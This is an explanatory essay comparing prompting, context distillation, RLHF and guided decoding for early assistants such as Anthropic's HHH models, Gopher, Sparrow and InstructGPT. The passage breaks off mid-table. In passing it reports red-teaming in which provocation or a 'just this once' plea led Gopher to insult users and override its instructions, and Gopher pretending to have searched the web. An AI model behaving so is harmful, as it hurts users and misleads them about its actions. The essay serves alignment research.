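Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). It was meant to attempt the task, give accurate information, admit what it didn't know, and politely refuse to help with dangerous acts. Their 4,600-word prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations between a person and an assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. The user's message came after these, so the most likely continuation was a reply from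 the same sort of assistant.

Two of the researchers wrote the prompt in what they called an ad hoc manner before the team had built any tests, so they could not have tailored it to the results. None of the prompt's conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, but the prompted models still often avoided harmful behaviour, which the researchers attributed to the "personality" the prompt conveyed. CTRL and GeDi needed labelled examples of each attribute, whereas a prompt can presumably also draw on associations in the training text, where polite and careful advisers seldom help with crimes.

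### Recognising the better answer

The researchers wrote about 200 test questions, roughly 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a mixed category. Each question came with a better and a worse answer, and a model passed if it gave the better one the higher score:

score(a) = log [P(a | q) / P(a)]

Here q is the question and a is the answer. P(a | q) alone would favour short answers, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Dividing by P(a), the probability of the answer without the question, removes much of this effect.

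Anthropic tested base models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt. The prompt raised scores and made them improve faster with model size, including on harmlessness, even though it gave no examples of harmlessness. Askell and colleagues called the effect modest relative to the overall goal.

The models scored best on honesty, which the researchers found "a bit ironic" because the same models made things up in conversation. The test only required a model to recognise the honest answer, not write one, so a model could score well and still make things up.

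Anthropic's prompt of fourteen conversations slightly improved the largest models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed so that larger models would do worse. Using examples from TruthfulQA itself as the prompt helped much more, so the fourteen conversations were far from the best prompt, at least for this test.

The prompt made small models worse at writing Python code, apparently by confusing them, but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Someone who tested it only on a model the size of GPT-2 might have concluded that it didn't work.

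### Toxicity and the wording of the request

Anthropic also took 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, half of them toxic, and averaged the toxicity scores of all the continuations. Without the HHH prompt, toxicity rose steadily with model size. The prompt reduced toxicity for non-toxic openings. For toxic openings, the reduction grew with model size and was large only in the two biggest models.

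The fourteen conversations may not explain all of the improvement, because the test combined them with a direct request. The unprompted models just continued each opening, but the prompted ones also received a request to finish the sentence with "something non-toxic", followed by the start of a reply promising to do so.

The toxicity test could easily mislead because the prompted models often went on to write the user's next message, such as "Thanks! This looks great!" These cheerful additions lowered the average toxicity by more than the prompt did, so Askell and colleagues blocked them. They also noted that methods designed to reduce toxicity, such as output filters and training on clean text, could lower the scores much further.

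### Which assistant people preferred

In about 6,000 comparisons, contractors talked to two models at once and chose the more helpful and honest reply at each turn.

| First model | Second model | First model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 52 billion parameters, full prompt | 200 million, full prompt | 84% |
| 52 billion, full prompt | 13 billion, full prompt | 55% |
| 52 billion, full prompt | 52 billion, one conversation | 53% |
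| 13 billion, full prompt | 13 billion, one conversation | 56% |

The other thirteen conversations thus added little that the contractors could see. The researchers suspected that hurried contractors were missing real differences between strong models, so these margins may be too small. (*In-Context Alignment* (2023), a later experiment with a base version of Llama 2, replaced the fixed conversations with examples retrieved for each question.)

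Askell and colleagues report that people significantly prefer prompted models, but their test included no unprompted model. They left it out because it would rarely have kept to the format of a conversation or stopped at the end of its turn. The omission was sensible, but it also shows that much of the prompt's effect was to establish that format.

### Context distillation

The HHH prompt took up roughly four fifths of the 8,192 tokens that Anthropic's models could process at once. It left less room for the user's text and used computing power and memory every time a model ran.

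A developer could try to avoid this by fine-tuning the model on the fourteen conversations, but fine-tuning has a different effect from prompting. Anthropic gave the example of a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model prompted with the list predicts 64 next, while fine-tuning on the list makes texts like it more probable but does not lead the model to start a new text with 64. With so few examples, fine-tuning can also damage the model's other abilities.

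Context distillation instead trains a model to behave without the prompt as it would with it. The loss is

L(θ) = D_KL( p_0(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is a piece of text, p_0 is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. D_KL is the KL divergence, as in PPLM's penalty, and is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose that after a user's question the prompted model gives a probability of 0.9 to starting an answer and 0.1 to asking another question, while the unprompted model gives 0.3 and 0.7. (These numbers are invented.) The loss is then

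0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7) ≈ 0.79

Training lowers it by moving the second pair of probabilities towards the first. In practice, the researchers did this in three steps:

1. They placed the HHH prompt before many pieces of text. Half came from ordinary training data and half from questions and answers on the website Stack Exchange.
2. They ran the 52-billion-parameter model and stored the probabilities of the 50 likeliest tokens at each position, treating all other tokens as one further option.
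3. They fine-tuned models of every size to give the same probabilities without the prompt.

Distillation freed the space the prompt had occupied in the context window and removed the computation needed to process it, much as Madotto and colleagues' adapters had reduced computation for PPLM. It might also allow prompts too long for a model to process at once. On many of Anthropic's tests, the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones, although contractors preferred the prompted version 54% of the time at both model sizes they compared. Fine-tuning directly on the conversations gave worse results, but much of the gap disappeared when the researchers added two sample conversations afterwards.

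A distilled model is trained to match the prompted model's behaviour, so it also learns the prompted model's mistakes. Developers can no longer change the assistant just by editing the prompt. The largest model supplied the probabilities for every size, so some of the smaller models' improvement may have come from copying a better model rather than from the prompt.

### Gopher's dialogue prompt

DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) prompted it with only the question "What am I thinking?" It produced a diary-like story about waking at night, something resembling a blog post, and a list of further questions.

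To make Gopher converse, DeepMind's researchers gave it a prompt of about 800 tokens. The prompt described an assistant that was respectful, polite, inclusive, knowledgeable and always truthful, then gave one sample conversation. In it, the assistant declined to give an opinion on President Biden, told a user with a tingling leg to ask a doctor, and responded to gibberish by asking the user to rephrase it. Anthropic's prompt had no example of the assistant declining a question.

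The researchers tested toxicity with 2,000 questions from RealToxicityPrompts. Without a prompt, larger models had responded to toxic text with more toxicity, up to about 7 billion parameters. With the dialogue prompt, toxicity tended to fall slightly with size from 117 million parameters up, except for the most toxic questions. The two trends come from different sets of inputs, so they show that the prompt changed the effect of size but can't be used to measure how much toxicity it removed. Rae and colleagues noted that Anthropic had found a similar effect with different models and a different toxicity detector, which makes a coincidence less likely.

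Prompted Gopher did much worse when someone tried to provoke it. In a parallel study by Perez and colleagues, another copy of Gopher wrote hostile questions, which led the assistant to insult the user and tell discriminatory jokes. As in AI Dungeon, the user's text could override the developer's prompt. Some replies even mentioned an instruction before breaking it. In one, the assistant began by saying that it was ignoring the request not to discuss political, social and religious issues.

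The conversations that DeepMind published include several other failures:

- Gopher named the wrong winner of the 2021 women's US Open, said that no South American country speaks French, gave e^(iπ) + 1 as 2, and then denied any uncertainty about its answers.
- It offered to look up the history of Prague Castle and answered as though it had done so, although it could not look anything up.
- It gave the weight of a *Tyrannosaurus rex* as up to 10 tons, then said that this was about three times the weight of a poodle.
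- Asked how to make someone's life hell, it declined in one conversation and suggested seeking help. In another it gave cruel suggestions after the user said that it was fine "just this once".

The researchers chose these examples from their own conversations and reported no failure rate. They wrote that successes and failures were both common and that the prompt did not produce "a consistently reliable or factual dialogue model".

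### A tie between prompting and fine-tuning

DeepMind also tested whether fine-tuning would produce better conversation than prompting. A program searched Gopher's web data for passages in which two speakers alternated for at least six paragraphs, as in a published interview. The researchers fine-tuned Gopher on about 5 billion tokens of this text, then asked people to choose between the fine-tuned model's replies and the prompted model's.

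In 1,400 ratings, people preferred the fine-tuned model to the prompted one 50% of the time, give or take 4 percentage points. The figure was 49% when the conversation continued with the fine-tuned model's replies, so the prompted model had not gained an advantage from conversations that continued with its own. Rae and colleagues were surprised and called for more rigorous tests.

Both models used the dialogue prompt, so this experiment tested whether fine-tuning added anything to it. Nobody had selected the training conversations for being helpful, accurate or harmless, as people do when they compare replies for RLHF. The tie suggests that more examples of dialogue add little once a prompt has established the format, but it doesn't show how much human judgements would add.

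### Limits that the developers found and limits they expected

Askell and colleagues called their prompt "a very useful baseline" and suggested prompting might help more than they had first expected. Neither they nor DeepMind wrote that prompting had failed, but Askell and colleagues did not expect it to produce fully aligned behaviour, for two main reasons.

Anthropic's researchers worried that a prompt may only get a model to imitate some mixture of its training text. An assistant should be honest about its own abilities, but a model imitating an honest person may imply that it can book a flight, because the person could. They also expected developers to train advanced models with other methods, including reinforcement learning, and thought prompts might not work so simply on those models.

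Anthropic's experiments did not test either reason. The first had some informal support, since Anthropic's models made things up and Gopher's offer to look up Prague Castle closely resembled the flight example. But such examples do not show that a better prompt would fail. DeepMind's sample conversation was a poor model of honesty about one's limits, since it ended with the assistant calling itself a genius that could do "pretty much anything" safe and inclusive. The second reason was a prediction about future systems, so it could not explain any weakness in the assistants of 2021.

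Anthropic was already preparing to use human feedback. Most of its paper is about preference models, another name for reward models, which Anthropic found did much better than imitation when answers could be ranked from worse to better. Prompting was a simple baseline for more ambitious methods, so Anthropic's interest in RLHF did not depend on first showing that a prompt was too weak.

DeepMind said it preferred to fix many harms after the original training. Rae and colleagues argued that developers can correct mistakes faster at that stage and that safe behaviour depends on the application. They mentioned fine-tuning and monitoring as possible tools. Their argument is against relying on changes to the original training data, and it supports prompts as much as RLHF.

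### Anthropic's step to RLHF

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) built on the HHH prompt. When feedback collection began, crowdworkers could use only the context-distilled model with 52 billion parameters. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more helpful one or, when trying to provoke harmful behaviour, the more harmful one. Conversations with this model alone produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

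These comparisons were used to train the first preference models, and every RLHF model then started from a context-distilled model. The prompt was useful here, even if it was not good enough for a finished assistant, because people can give little useful feedback when both replies ignore the question.

Crowdworkers preferred the RLHF models to the distilled model. The comparison may have favoured RLHF somewhat, because Bai and colleagues turned off nucleus sampling for all models after finding that the RLHF models gave better replies without it. They concluded that there was little reason to deploy models without this kind of fine-tuning, mainly because large RLHF models were easier to use than raw ones and had not lost ability. They did not single out prompting as a failure.

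The new preference models chose the better answer in 86% of the original HHH tests, far more than the prompted or distilled models, but they could still favor answers that only looked honest. In their worst mistake, they strongly preferred a fluent but inaccurate account of US presidential elections, supposedly based on a Google search, to an admission of not knowing.

### DeepMind's step to RLHF

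Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, used a similar method to build Sparrow. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, a dialogue prompt based on Gopher's and revised the prompt after seeing how the model behaved. Raters then compared the model's replies and tried to make it break specific rules, such as those against making threats or giving financial advice.

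The prompted model produced harmful language only rarely or when users provoked it, less than the published Gopher conversations might suggest. The researchers therefore based their ideas for rules on existing studies of harm instead of the model's failures. The model often broke rules about helpfulness and correctness, which covered faults such as repetition and claiming to have a body.

The researchers made Sparrow by fine-tuning Chinchilla on replies that people had preferred and that followed the rules, then applying reinforcement learning. Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, less often than with the prompted model, and people also preferred Sparrow's answers. Sparrow did not improve on the rules about stereotypes, insults, or medical and legal advice, partly because the researchers had collected less data on them.

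By September 2022, Anthropic and DeepMind had both measured an advantage for RLHF over their own prompted models. These measurements are much better evidence than the hand-picked conversations of 2021, but the prompted models were starting points for the RLHF projects, and nobody had tried to find the best possible prompt.

Sparrow's advantage came partly from choosing among several replies, as well as from changed weights. The finished system generated eight candidate replies, four with the help of a web search, and used the reward models to choose one. When it cited evidence, people judged 78% of its answers plausible and supported. The figure was 70% for prompted Chinchilla when it could decide whether to search, and 68% for a version trained with reinforcement learning that chose between only two replies. Choosing among several replies also made people like the prompted model's answers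 more, so human feedback could improve a prompted base model without changing its weights. Sparrow still used a dialogue prompt after RLHF.

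## InstructGPT: prompted GPT-3 against a model trained on human feedback

OpenAI compared RLHF with prompting on requests from its customers. It announced the result in January 2022 and published the full study in March. The researchers also tested a model fine-tuned only on written examples, so the results give some idea of what the model learned from people's answers and what from their rankings.

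### Eighty written answers

OpenAI had already changed GPT-3's behaviour with a very small amount of fine-tuning. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3 on 80 questions and answers. They chose sensitive topics, such as health, terrorism and relationships, and wrote down the position the model should take on each. For example, it should treat beauty as subjective and should not diagnose illnesses. A professional writer answered the questions to match these positions. Seventy questions were on broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and ten were on topics that GPT-3 had handled badly.

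To test whether good writing alone would help, the researchers fine-tuned control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Three people rated each model's answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written them. The models trained on the 80 answers scored significantly higher than the base models, and the largest models improved most. Their toxicity scores were also lower than the base models', and the control models' scores fell in between. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart among the training questions. On 12 of 18 tests of general ability, the full-sized model stayed within 1% of the base model's accuracy, and on the other six it stayed within 3%.

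Solaiman and Dennison gave two reasons for fine-tuning. Training a new model from scratch for each application would not be practical, and Gehman and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on non-toxic text reduced toxicity more than filters or control tokens did. In giving the second reason, the OpenAI researchers directly stated that some steering methods were less effective, but they relied on another team's results and left out PPLM, which had scored better than fine-tuning in the same study (though it had fewer chances to produce toxic text). They also mentioned DExperts but did not test it.

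They also did not test a prompt. The 80 answers together were too long for one, because each had at least 40 words and GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. But a few would have fitted, and testing a prompt with those would have shown how much the fine-tuning added.

The researchers described the process as relatively cheap. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), an outside study of values in GPT-3, describes the human involvement as welcome but the process as labour-intensive, time-consuming and expensive.

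### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

InstructGPT needed a much larger set of examples because it had to handle whatever customers asked. Most of the requests came from the Playground, where customers were trying an early InstructGPT that OpenAI had trained only on written answers. Customers of ordinary GPT-3 seldom wrote plain instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* illustrates the difference with invented examples based on real use. A GPT-3 customer who wanted a simple summary might end the prompt with "I rephrased it for him in plain terms that a second grader could understand:", while an InstructGPT customer could write "Summarize this for a second-grade student".

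OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom it called labellers, after testing how well they recognised sensitive text and how often they agreed with the researchers. Training then had three steps:

1. Labellers wrote answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict those answers. This supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts, some of which recombined examples from the same instruction.
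2. For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters.
3. The researchers fine-tuned the supervised model by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores, using about 31,000 further prompts.

For each pair of outputs in a ranking, the reward model's loss is

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

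Here x is the prompt, y_w is the output the labeller preferred, y_l is the other output, and r is the reward. The difference between two rewards therefore estimates the log-odds that a labeller will prefer the first output. If labellers prefer one answer three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, and its reward should be higher by ln 3, or about 1.1.

In the third step, the researchers subtracted a KL penalty for moving away from the supervised model. They also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because without it the model did worse on several academic tests. The name InstructGPT refers to this final version.

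Two of the researchers competed to write the few-shot prefix for the prompted version of GPT-3. Each spent an hour writing two candidates, and the winner was the one that earned GPT-3 the highest average score from the reward model. The researchers placed it before every customer's request.

### Which outputs people preferred

The test requests came from customers who had contributed no training data. Labellers compared the models' outputs, and the table shows how often they preferred InstructGPT's. All the models in the table have 175 billion parameters.

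| InstructGPT compared with | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix | 71 ± 4% |
| The supervised model | 73 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% |

FLAN and T0 are collections of academic language tasks written as instructions. Labellers preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to plain GPT-3, with 175 billion.

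The prefix took an hour's work and substantially reduced InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3, from nearly 6 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1. A better prefix might have reduced it further, especially one written for a single task. This one had to cover customer requests ranging from story writing to sorting tweets, whereas a developer would normally write a prompt for their own product.

The requests also favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for an earlier version of it. The researchers acknowledged this and ran a second test on prompts that customers had sent to ordinary GPT-3. They left out the few-shot prefix because these prompts were already designed for GPT-3. The results did not change significantly. This second test also compares RLHF with prompting, using prompts from many customers instead of one researcher's prefix. The quality of those prompts probably varied a lot. The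 published illustrations include carefully arranged examples, but also a list that repeats the sentence "I like to play Call of Duty".

The people who judged the outputs had also supplied the training data, which was another possible source of bias. A separate group of labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often.

On closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a supplied article, the answer should use only information in the prompt. InstructGPT made things up in 21% of outputs on these tasks, and GPT-3 in 41%. InstructGPT also more often followed explicit limits, such as a request for no more than two paragraphs.

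The evidence from TruthfulQA is less clear. The researchers wrote in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, yet in the results section they described the improvement in human ratings as small but significant. They thanked two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that its automatic measure had overstated the gains.

InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories about how this might help.

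### Written answers and rankings

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the four main conditions ranked in the expected order, from worst to best: plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with the prefix, the supervised model trained on written answers, and the models trained with a reward model based on rankings.

The advantage of training on written answers over using a prefix is less certain. In direct comparisons, InstructGPT beat the supervised model and prefixed GPT-3 by almost the same margin, which would suggest that those two were about equally good. The ranking comes from a different measure, in which the researchers compared every model with the supervised one. Together, the results suggest that the supervised model was clearly better than plain GPT-3 but had a smaller advantage over GPT-3 with a good prefix.

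The 73% preference for InstructGPT over the supervised model is the best measure of what the reward training added. It does not show that training on rankings improves a model more than training on the same amount of writing, because the reward training also brought in new data. Labellers wrote nearly 90% of the prompts for supervised training, while customers wrote about 80% of the reward model's prompts and all of those for reinforcement learning. The test requests also came from customers, so some of the improvement may have come from training on similar requests.

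Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute, and RLHF took 60. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion operations per second.) RLHF therefore used about 12 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning, but less than 2% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to train GPT-3.

### Toxicity depended on the instruction

The researchers also tested toxicity on 5,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, choosing more toxic openings than the standard test does. When they asked for a polite, respectful and unbiased continuation, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it had no advantage without that request. The table gives the average toxicity scores from Perspective for the models with 175 billion parameters.

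| Instruction | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be maximally biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

The respectful instruction had no effect on GPT-3's toxicity score, but it lowered InstructGPT's by 16%. RLHF had made the model more responsive to prompts, including harmful ones, but not less toxic by default. Under the offensive instruction, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The researchers called this tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. During training, they had told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first.

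Human raters confirmed the pattern for the first two rows. They also rated the supervised model's continuations the least toxic, but liked them least and thought they followed poorly from the openings. The researchers suspected that these continuations were very short or degenerate.

The toxicity results do not include GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix. Anthropic's base models were less toxic when given fourteen sample conversations and a request to avoid toxic text, so the prefix might have made GPT-3 respond to the instruction to be respectful too.

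### Guided decoding was not in the test

The study did not test PPLM, GeDi or control codes, so it can't show whether RLHF is better than those methods. It also did not test GPT-3 steered during generation by OpenAI's reward model, which would have shown how much of the improvement required changing GPT-3's weights.

The InstructGPT paper's review of related work describes PPLM and GeDi in one sentence, as ways of steering a model with a second, usually smaller model. The paper later says that "a promising future path is combining RLHF with other methods of steerability", and gives control codes and changes to sampling as examples.

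In its January announcement, OpenAI likewise listed control tokens for safety and "steering model generations", citing CTRL, GeDi and PPLM, and added, "We are exploring these ideas and others in our ongoing alignment research." These remarks make it unlikely that OpenAI had tried guided decoding and rejected it as too weak. But the announcement refers only to research, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was considering guided decoding for a product.

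OpenAI's stated reasons for RLHF were mostly about its benefits. According to the announcement, OpenAI used human preferences as the reward because safety problems are "complex and subjective" and simple automatic measures do not fully capture them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives two more reasons. The researchers wanted general methods that would also work on future AI systems, and RLHF was already part of several proposals for controlling systems more capable than people. They also wanted to test alignment research on products in use, where they could see what worked. These two reasons would have applied however well guided decoding performed.

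The models OpenAI announced as its default were updated versions of those in the published test. OpenAI explained in a footnote that it had trained them on the same human data using a slightly different method.

### Why RLHF and guided decoding share a target

The mathematics gives another reason not to treat the study as a verdict on guided decoding. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that RLHF with a KL penalty and many decoding methods can aim at the same set of probabilities. Let p(x) be the original model's probability for a whole text x, r(x) the reward and β the size of the penalty. RLHF looks for the model π with the highest value of

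J(π) = E_π[ r(x) ] − β · KL(π ‖ p)

E_π means the average over texts generated by π. Without the penalty, the best π would always generate the text with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues pointed out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

To find the best solution with the penalty, write the KL divergence as the average of log π(x) − log p(x) and collect the terms:

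J(π) = −β · E_π[ log( π(x) / (p(x) e^(r(x)/β)) ) ]

Now define a target model by multiplying each text's original probability by its reward factor:

π*(x) = p(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of p(x) e^(r(x)/β) over all texts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the target into the previous line gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so the best possible model is π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of this kind for any β and notes that the result was familiar from earlier work on control.

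If r(x) = log p(a | x) and β = 1, the target distribution is p(x) p(a | x) / p(a), which equals p(x | a) by Bayes' rule. PPLM and GeDi are based on this same factorization.

Korbak and colleagues used this result to separate the question of what probabilities a developer wants from the question of how to produce text that follows them. RLHF trains a new model to approximate the target probabilities, while weighted decoding, PPLM and filters keep the original model and change how it generates text. Poor output can therefore come from a bad target or from a bad approximation to a good one. PPLM's repetitive "space" text had a bad target, because the word list rewarded the word regardless of its meaning.

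### How closely the formula fits InstructGPT

InstructGPT differs from the simple formula in two ways. The p(x) in its penalty is the supervised model rather than plain GPT-3, so people's written answers had already shaped the starting point. Its objective also has a third term, because the researchers mixed in the original training text.

InstructGPT's reward measures preference between answers rather than the probability of a named attribute. Suppose labellers prefer answer A to answer B three times out of four. At β = 1, the target triples A's probability relative to B's. OpenAI used β = 0.02, which raises that factor of 3 to the 50th power, so the target multiplies A's probability relative to B's by about 7 × 10²³. Training is unlikely to bring a model close to such an extreme target, so the result also depends on when training stops.

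According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. The penalty did matter for InstructGPT. People rated models poorly when its coefficient, β, was 0 or 2, and rated them highest when it was about 0.01 to 0.02. But the penalty did not preserve all of GPT-3's abilities. Even at 100 times the usual size, it did not restore the lost performance on two reading tests, so the researchers mixed in the original training text. Guided decoding leaves those abilities in the base model, and a developer can recover them by turning the steering off.

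Korbak and colleagues called their account preliminary and said it gave little guidance on choosing settings such as β. The shared target helps to identify differences that could explain why one method works better, but it does not show that the methods work equally well.

### Where the methods differ

| Method | Source of the signal | What it scores | When steering needs extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
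| PPLM | A word list or small classifier | Unfinished text | At every token |
| GeDi | Labelled examples of one attribute | Each possible next token | At every token |
| Choosing among replies | Any classifier or reward model | Whole replies | For every reply |
| InstructGPT | People's rankings of answers | Whole replies | Once, in training |

The signal is probably the most important difference for a general assistant, because labellers can rank two answers to an unexpected request without anyone having named the relevant attribute in advance. The results for FLAN and T0 also suggest that the relevance of the data matters more than the amount. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection, and the resulting models did no better than GPT-3 with the prefix and worse than the model trained on 13,000 prompts. The researchers thought the academic tasks were too narrow.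 Only about 18% of customers' requests were for classification or question answering, while about 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

Guided decoding could have used the same rankings. A more technical advantage of RLHF is that it scores whole replies. The exact way to reach the target one token at a time is

π*(x_t | x_<t) ∝ p(x_t | x_<t) · E[ e^(r(x)/β) | x_1:t ]

The last factor is an average over all the ways the original model might finish the text. Suppose a customer asks for no more than two paragraphs. If, to use invented numbers, 80% of replies that begin with "Briefly" stay within the limit and 40% of those that begin with "There" do, then the probability of "Briefly" relative to "There" should double. A guide has to make this prediction after one word, whereas a reward model scores the finished reply.

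RLHF does not completely avoid the problem of scoring unfinished text, because training still involves working out which tokens led to a high reward. To help with this, OpenAI used a second, 6-billion-parameter network, called a value function, to predict the reward from an unfinished reply. A model guiding GPT-3's decoding would need to make similar predictions. This is difficult but possible, since FUDGE's classifier learned to do something similar for a single attribute.

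The difference in compute is easier to estimate. A guide built like GeDi but with 6 billion parameters would run twice for each token, adding about 7% to the compute of a model with 175 billion. If each run takes roughly two operations per parameter, the 60 petaflop/s-days that OpenAI used for reinforcement learning would be enough to guide about 200 billion tokens. Beyond that, RLHF takes less compute, provided the developer does not have to retrain the model. A guide would take less compute for a small service or for preferences that change often, but it would have to run alongside the main model and would add a short delay to every token.

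## Later experiments that repeat the comparison

OpenAI had not tested InstructGPT against guided decoding, and nobody had searched hard for the best prompt for a base model. Between 2023 and 2026, other researchers ran some of these missing comparisons on newer models. Most of those models came out in 2023 or 2024, so we can't tell from the results how the methods would compare on later ones.

### Prompts against guided decoding

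Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, compared prompts with several kinds of guided decoding, including FUDGE, DExperts and NeuroLogic. They used three models with 7 billion parameters, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which was fine-tuned to carry out requests. NeuroLogic evaluates each candidate token by having the model finish the text greedily from that token and scoring the result.

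The researchers used very plain prompts and did not try to improve the wording. To get positive text, they gave the model an opening and told it to continue with a positive sentiment. A second version added two solved examples. Three crowdworkers then scored each output from 1 to 10 for how well it met the request. The table gives the average scores for the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, and the last column shows the scores for text that Ashok wrote himself.

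| Task | Instruction | Instruction and examples | FUDGE | NeuroLogic | Ashok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid toxic text | 7.86 | 7.72 | 7.35 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| Be positive | 8.11 | 7.69 | 7.49 | 7.53 | 8.04 |
| Write about world news | 7.89 | 7.72 | 7.14 | 7.21 | 7.84 |
| Be sensationalist | 7.20 | 7.04 | 7.18 | 6.93 | 7.24 |
| Be exciting | 7.53 | 7.55 | 6.97 | 7.03 | 7.44 |

A prompt did better than guided decoding on all five tasks, though by only 0.02 on sensationalism. Prompts also did about as well as the human writer, but this is a weak baseline because there was only one writer, who was also one of the researchers.

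Guided decoding was as effective as before, but the models used for prompting had changed. FUDGE scored 7.38 for avoiding toxic text with the base version of Mistral and 7.35 with the tuned version, while the base model scored 6.48 without steering. The researchers gave instructions only to the tuned models, so the prompting result shows the combined effect of a prompt and the training that taught the model to follow it. GPT-3 customers in 2020 could write prompts, but their model had not had this training.

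The comparison may also understate how well the guided methods can perform. Ashok and Póczos chose the settings from five sample outputs on the sentiment task. They also trained the classifiers on texts that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had labelled as fitting or not fitting a short description. Any mistakes in those labels would have hurt the guided methods but not the prompts.

This way of labelling removes much of the work that had limited GeDi and FUDGE. A developer can describe an attribute such as "understandable by a 5-year-old" and get a training set without hiring anyone to label it. The researchers did not try a reward model trained on people's rankings, though.

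### Counting words and writing irony

Prompts did much worse when the request was for an exact number of words. On openings from RealToxicityPrompts, the tuned Mistral kept to a limit of ten words 78% of the time, but it wrote exactly ten words only 14% of the time and exactly five only 12%. NeuroLogic was worse still, at 9% and 3%. NeuroLogic did better than the prompt at writing exactly two sentences (100% against 92%) or three (96% against 88%), but worse at writing exactly one (50% against 88%).

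Ashok and Póczos also report a "catastrophic failure" on parts of speech. No output from any method had exactly one noun or exactly two verbs, on any of the five sets of openings. This looks more like a fault in the program that checked the outputs than a failure of the methods. The program also counted zero pronouns in nearly every output, even when reranking alone had steered the model, though it is hard to write many short stories without "he", "she" or "it". A counter that almost always returned zero would produce all three results.

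Irony was the only aspect of style in which the human writer was clearly ahead, scoring 7.91 against 7.65 for the best prompt. The researchers had no guided results for it because FUDGE took 14 hours to write five stories and NeuroLogic had not finished one after 24 hours. Adding examples to the prompt lowered the score to 7.18. The model often wrote a suitable story, then made up another writing prompt and answered that too, much as GPT-3 had done with the moon landing. The researchers could easily have cut the text off at that point, but they decided that this would help the prompt unfairly.

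### Turning a base model into an assistant with a few examples

Other researchers asked whether a better prompt could replace fine-tuning. In August 2023, *In-Context Alignment* tested the base version of Llama 2, Meta's family of models. For each of 300 test questions, a program searched 9,716 stored questions with answers from ChatGPT and added the most similar ones, about nine on average, to the prompt. GPT-4 then compared the model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions.

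The 13-billion-parameter base model won 11.4% of the comparisons without examples, 62.9% with examples picked at random, and 78.4% with similar ones. Llama 2 Chat, the same-size version that Meta trained with RLHF, won 84.1%. The gap between Llama 2 Chat and the prompted base model looked small partly because the opponent was weak. Against ChatGPT, the prompted base model won or drew 38% of the time, and Llama 2 Chat did so 58% of the time.

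Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) got good results from a fixed prompt called URIAL, which they describe in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. It has three examples and about 1,000 tokens, so it is much shorter than Anthropic's prompt of fourteen conversations. They wrote the example answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a short summary. They placed a system prompt, a general description of how the assistant should behave, before the examples. They adapted it from one that Meta recommended for Llama 2 Chat, so by 2023 developers were also using prompts with models already trained with RLHF.

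GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, and ChatGPT scored the answers to 200 harmful requests for safety. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2:

| Version | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of six scores |
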